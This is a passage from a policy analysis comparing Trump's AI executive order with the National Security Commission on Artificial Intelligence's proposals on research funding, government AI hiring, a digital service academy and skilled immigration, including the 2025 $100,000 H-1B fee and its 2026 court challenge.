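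American companies stayed ahead without anything like the recommended budget increase, which is strong evidence against the broad form of the commissioners' warning. It also supports the White House's assumption that industry would pay most of the cost. It does not show that the order helped, because the United States was already ahead in 2019 and companies had their own reasons to invest.

The commissioners made the narrower claim that, for basic research, private investment was "necessary but insufficient". CSIS similarly argued that public and private research complement each other. Federal agencies funded early AI programs from the 1950s onward and much of the work on neural networks and computer vision that companies later turned into products. Companies also tend to underinvest in research whose benefits spread well beyond the firm that pays for it. CSIS's examples were AI interpretability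 (the study of how models work inside), cybersecurity and privacy.

The current lead in models does not refute this argument. If basic research takes decades to produce results, today's models depend partly on grants from long before 2019, and the damage from a shortfall in 2025 might not appear for many years. But the same delay weakens the case for the commissioners' timetable, since money that reached laboratories in 2025 or 2026 could hardly have decided which country led in 2026. The argument also supports public funding in general but provides no way to determine how much is enough.

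The commissioners were concerned about universities' access to computing power and data as well as grants. In 2020 NSCAI described a growing divide between companies and academic researchers, when developing a leading-edge model could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It proposed a shared National AI Research Resource, starting with a $25 million pilot year, to give researchers and students computing time and government data. The cost barrier affects who does the research more than which country leads. The United States could stay ahead through its companies even if its universities lost the ability to check the companies' work or pursue ideas with no obvious market.

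Defense has separate needs, because a good commercial model may still fail in battle. Civilian research budgets address this problem only indirectly. The commissioners separately asked for $8 billion a year for the Pentagon's own AI research. Peterson put spending on that research at about $1.5 billion in 2021. NITRD counted only about $0.9 billion for the Pentagon in 2025, but this does not prove a decline, because definitions of military AI vary widely. In its fiscal 2021 request, for example, the Pentagon listed $1.7 billion for AI-enabled autonomy in addition to $800 million for AI development.

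Researchers could test the claims about basic research and universities by studying the proposals that NSF could not fund in 2017 and 2018. They could compare applicants who narrowly won grants with similarly rated applicants who did not, and see which of them stayed in universities and whose results companies later used. Tracing the main methods in today's leading models back to whoever paid for them would show how much the companies still rely on public research. The military could test whether commercial systems work under its own conditions. To justify a particular sum, such as $32 billion, officials would also need to know how quickly the returns fall as the budget grows.

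## The disagreement over talent

Trump and the commissioners both wanted more Americans to learn to build and use AI. The commissioners also wanted the United States to admit and keep more foreign specialists, whereas Trump restricted skilled immigration in 2020 and again in 2025.

### Section 7 of the order

In section 7 of the order, Trump told agencies that award educational grants to treat AI as a priority in their existing fellowship and service programs. These ranged from high school fellowships to awards for early-career professors. They included scholarships for service, which pay for a degree in return for government work, and direct commissioning, through which the armed forces appoint civilians with special skills as officers. The order did little else to bring AI specialists into government.

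Agencies had to give preference to American citizens as far as the law allowed and report their plans to the Select Committee's chairs every year. The committee had 90 days to recommend further steps on education and the workforce, also with a focus on citizens. Trump did not mention immigration in the order, and section 7 created no new program.

The case for this approach starts from the number of people whose jobs AI will change. Trump's objectives covered users of AI as well as researchers, and he wanted to train both through apprenticeships, skills programs and computer science teaching. Most workers will never design an AI system, but many will have to use one, and admitting more foreign experts does not train them. A government that pays for someone's degree also has reason to favor citizens, because security clearances generally require citizenship.

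But the existing programs were small. NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations*, from July 2020, reported that CyberCorps, a federal scholarship program for cybersecurity, produced an average of 275 graduates a year. The Pentagon's SMART scholarships produced about 315, and only half of the 2019 awards went to students of digital subjects. Making AI a priority within programs of this size could supply at most a few hundred specialists a year.

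### People already in government

The commissioners started with the government's own staff. Their interim report described a "severe shortage of AI knowledge" in the Pentagon and elsewhere, which made projects slower and more expensive. They wanted every national security organization to have people who could perform six functions:

- plan and carry out a strategy for the whole organization
- buy and maintain software and hardware
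- manage and analyze data
- write software when no existing product meets the need
- test and evaluate systems
- decide when and how to use AI

Only a core of these people would be AI experts. The rest, including senior leaders, needed to understand the basics well enough to buy and use the technology sensibly. The commissioners also wanted everyone to learn about its ethical risks.

They proposed four steps that the armed forces and intelligence agencies could take soon. The military reserves would record what their members did in civilian life, since a reservist might work as a programmer. Employees would earn bonuses for completing AI courses. The aptitude test for military recruits would measure computational thinking, the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer can carry out. The services would treat coding like a foreign language, testing people's proficiency and paying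 them extra for it.

These ideas were inexpensive, and work on some had already begun. Britain's Royal Air Force was testing course bonuses, and the US Air Force was developing the coding incentive and exploring an aptitude test. But the commissioners had no results from any of them, so they could not show that people who earned bonuses would use their new skills or stay in government.

### Recruiting specialists

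The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence found that the government already had "the vast majority of the authorities it needs" to hire AI specialists. Agencies could skip parts of the normal hiring process for scientific and technical jobs, or bring in outside experts as consultants. Many agencies rarely used these options, and the commissioners blamed cautious human resources teams and vague job descriptions.

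In March 2020 NSCAI reported that human resources staff had wide discretion over who qualified for a job, more than the technical experts who would work with the new employee. As a result, it said, the Pentagon had told world-class programmers and AI practitioners that they were underqualified. A 19-year-old who had won AI competitions could enter only at a junior pay grade. The commissioners wanted technical staff to choose their own colleagues, partly by looking at three examples of each applicant's best work. They also wanted AI recruits to have an interim secret clearance within 20 days, because people who waited months often took private-sector jobs.

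Private salaries were often several times higher than the government's. By 2021 the commissioners nevertheless thought pay was a smaller obstacle than the belief, often correct, that government technologists could not do meaningful work with modern tools. NSCAI's *Technical Talent in Government* bases this view on staff discussions with two Pentagon bodies, one of which was the Defense Innovation Board, chaired by Schmidt, so the evidence is rather thin. The argument is still plausible, and it implies that hiring reform would do little good if recruits arrived to find old computers and no usable data.

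The interim report also supported more staff exchanges with industry but did not specify how many. The military already sent a few officers to work in companies. Bringing company employees into government was harder because of security clearances, intellectual property and confidentiality agreements.

The interim report mentioned a digital service academy only as something that "some have also called for", but eight months later the commissioners formally proposed one. It would be a civilian counterpart to West Point, with free tuition, technical degrees and five years of government service after graduation. It would open with 500 students, and Congress would provide $40 million over two years for administration, not including land and buildings. The commissioners argued that scholarship programs scattered graduates across the government, whereas an academy would give them a shared culture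 and a common aim of modernizing the government. The military academies supplied only 15 to 20 percent of new junior officers but a much larger share of senior leaders.

The academy's first students would have arrived in the third year of the plan, so even if Congress had approved it in 2020, they would have graduated around 2026. A second proposal, the National Reserve Digital Corps, could have started sooner. Its members would have kept their ordinary jobs and worked for the government at least 38 days a year.

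### The national supply

Better government recruitment would not create more specialists. The commissioners reported that the number of computer science majors was growing ten times as fast as the number of tenure-track professors. Universities advertised more posts but struggled to fill them, partly because companies hired away AI researchers and research funding was limited. Chinese universities created about 400 AI-related majors in 2019.

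At that stage the commissioners were still studying what to do about education. In 2021 they recommended a new version of the National Defense Education Act, which Congress passed in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The new act would fund 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 doctoral fellowships and 500 postdoctoral posts in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) over five years, at a cost of $7.2 billion. The proposal had the same aim as section 7 but went much further.

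The commissioners also thought that American AI depended heavily on foreigners. The interim report cited a study that found that most workers in AI-related jobs, and most students in AI-related graduate programs, were not originally from the United States. The commissioners concluded that the country should strengthen "high-skilled immigration opportunities", but had not yet chosen particular visa reforms.

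| Idea | Status in November 2019 | Later recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses and tests for technical skills | Proposed | Repeated in March 2020 |
| Fuller use of hiring powers | Proposed | Training for recruiters, work samples and faster clearances |
| Exchanges with industry | Proposed, without numbers | Repeated in March 2020 |
| Digital service academy | Mentioned as other people's idea | Formal proposal in July 2020 |
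| Education reform | Under study | New education act in 2021 |
| More skilled immigration | Supported in principle | Specific visa and green card reforms in 2021 |
| Closer visa checks on some Chinese researchers | Under study | Targeted measures against technology transfer, not broad restrictions |

In 2021, the commissioners illustrated the scale of the shortage by comparing the country's more than 430,000 open computer science jobs with its 71,000 new computer science graduates a year. This comparison makes the shortage look worse than it is, because people who change jobs fill many vacancies, graduates of other subjects also become programmers, and most of the open jobs were unrelated to AI research.

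### Green cards and visa restrictions

NSCAI's *The Talent Competition Blueprint for Action* (2021) asked Congress to offer green cards (permanent residence) to foreign students who earned a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university, had a job offer in a STEM field and passed security vetting. The offer covered every STEM subject, not only AI, and the cards would not count against existing limits. CSET's *AI Commission Immigrants Key to America's Tech Competitiveness* estimated that this would mean about 10,000 cards a year. The commissioners also wanted to double employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000 and create new visas for entrepreneurs and for specialists in emerging technologies.

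Trump, by contrast, had restricted the entry of foreign students and workers in 2020. In May he barred entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organizations that supported China's policy of turning civilian technology to military use. In June he suspended the entry of most new workers on H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled employees, arguing that Americans who had lost jobs in the pandemic should not have to compete with them.

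The May ban was fairly similar to an idea in the interim report, which was to tighten visa checks on Chinese researchers with military ties. The June suspension conflicted with the commission's position because it applied to skilled workers regardless of security risk.

The conflict widened in September 2025, when Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000, according to *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026). Trump said that companies had exploited the program "to replace, rather than supplement, American workers" with cheaper and less skilled labor.

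The commissioners had also found fault with the H-1B program. A worker waiting for a green card depends on the employer who sponsors it and cannot easily quit or demand better pay. That gives employers a reason to prefer such workers to Americans. The commissioners wanted more green cards and easier job changes so that foreign employees could bargain on equal terms, whereas Trump made hiring them more expensive.

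Each remedy has a drawback. More green cards would give some Americans more competitors for jobs, even if those competitors no longer worked for less. A flat fee discourages employers from using the visa for cheap labor, but a university or start-up that wants one exceptional researcher would also have to pay it.

The fee did not apply to people already in the country on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B recipients. It therefore spared many of the graduates the commissioners most wanted to keep, and mainly affected people employers recruited directly from abroad. Few employers had paid it by July 2026.

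A federal judge struck down the fee on 8 June 2026 as a tax that Congress had never authorized, and an appeals court refused to suspend the ruling. Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security had proposed a $103,265 fee through the ordinary rulemaking process. According to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026), Trump extended the original requirement in September to 21 September 2027 and ordered closer scrutiny of employers that hire foreign workers.

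Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) reported a 92 percent fall in H-1B registrations by large outsourcing firms. If the fee caused the fall, it affected the kind of employer Trump had complained about. But the figure does not show whether Americans got the jobs, or whether the firms moved the work abroad.

Congress came close to adopting part of the commission's plan. An opinion article in The Hill described a House bill that would have exempted foreign STEM doctoral graduates from per-country limits on green cards and created a visa for about 3,000 entrepreneurs a year. Congress dropped both measures from the final law, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

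### Research security

Supporters of tighter limits on Chinese students had a security argument as well as an economic one. USCC (2020), a report by a body that advises Congress on China, described Chinese government programs that sponsored promising students at foreign universities and encouraged them to return, and other organizations that collected know-how from those who stayed abroad. Even a Chinese researcher who settles in America might therefore pass technology back to China, which complicates the claim that the United States benefits whenever someone stays.

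In 2019 the commissioners were considering creating a task force on academic espionage and classifying some federally funded AI research. They also wanted the government to share more declassified information with universities, whose leaders had asked for clearer guidance. But they worried that careless investigations would cast suspicion on people because of their ethnicity.

By 2021 the commissioners had decided that restricting immigration was "far too blunt a tool" against technology transfer, as CSET quoted them. If American companies could not bring researchers to the United States, they might move laboratories to countries where secrets were harder to protect. The commissioners also saw emigration as a problem for Beijing, which would have to either lose more experts or stop them from leaving. Schmidt told Congress that Chinese researchers were the leading authors on the key AI papers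 and that expelling them would damage American AI.

His point is strong against a general ban, such as Senator Tom Cotton's proposal to keep Chinese students out of STEM subjects, but weaker against refusing particular people with military ties. To judge the harder cases in between, officials would need to know how much valuable knowledge leaks through students and how much through hacking, investment or published research.

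### Where specialists come from and whether they stay

Foreign students still make up most of the enrollment in the graduate programs that supply AI researchers. The National Foundation for American Policy's *U.S. Immigration Policy and the Competition with China* (2023) put their share at 71 percent of full-time graduate students in computer and information sciences and 73 percent in electrical and computer engineering. The share is lower across science and engineering as a whole, where ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates* (2025) found that students on temporary visas earned between 25 and 40 percent of advanced degrees from 2012 to 2021. Both organizations argue for keeping more of these graduates, but these figures cover only enrollment and degrees.

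Whether foreign talent stays in the United States is less certain. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent* found that many highly skilled Chinese students remained after graduating. But the commission's interim report cited an estimate that about a third of AI researchers worldwide worked in a different country from the one where they earned their doctorate, which suggests that they could also leave.

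The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) concluded that the American STEM workforce would depend on both domestic and foreign talent for the foreseeable future. It attributed the country's appeal to its research universities, open research and clusters of innovative companies rather than to a central recruitment program. This explanation implies that visa policy is only one influence on where researchers go, and that cuts to university research could drive some away even if visas were easy to get.

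### What became of the hiring ideas

The commissioners had more success with hiring than with immigration. They wrote several of their March 2020 proposals as provisions for the fiscal 2021 NDAA, and Congress adopted some of them. The law told the Pentagon to train human resources staff in hiring technical workers and to test using work samples to judge applicants. These measures addressed the commission's complaint directly, but they were modest remedies for a problem that the commissioners in 2021 called the greatest impediment to being ready for AI by 2025.

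The academy made less progress and has not opened. In October 2021, GAO, Congress's watchdog agency, brought together federal technology leaders and outside experts to discuss what such a school should look like.

In 2025 the second Trump administration closed some routes into government. In February Trump ordered an end to the Presidential Management Fellows program, which the interim report had called a central pathway for graduate students. In March the General Services Administration shut down 18F, a team of technologists that built software for other agencies.

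The administration began recruiting again in December 2025, when the Office of Personnel Management announced the US Tech Force, a new program that aimed to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. The program resembles the commission's ideas about temporary service, and its target is well above the output of the two scholarship programs in 2020. But people who leave after two years take their knowledge with them, so the program cannot by itself provide the permanent technical staff that the commissioners wanted.

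### Whether training at home could replace recruitment from abroad

Past H-1B lotteries offer one of the best tests. Employers applied for more visas than the government could issue, so chance decided which of them got the workers they wanted. Researchers can compare the winners with the losers to see whether the losers hired more Americans, moved work abroad or did less work. For this debate, a study would have to separate AI research from routine programming, because Americans may be able to replace foreign workers in only one of them. The $100,000 fee is a poorer test because AI tools were changing the demand for programmers at the same time.

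A second question is how quickly American universities could train more citizens. If the government first paid for extra professors and doctoral places at only some universities, researchers could see whether those universities produced more American AI specialists or merely drew students away from physics and mathematics. They would also have to check where the new professors came from, because a plan to train more Americans may depend on recruiting teachers from abroad when most graduate students in computing are foreign.

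Finally, someone would have to follow both American and foreign graduates for about ten years, recording where they worked and what they contributed. Replacing lost foreign researchers one for one would not be enough if a few exceptional people make most of the important advances. Training replacements would also take years, since a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 is unlikely to finish before 2032.
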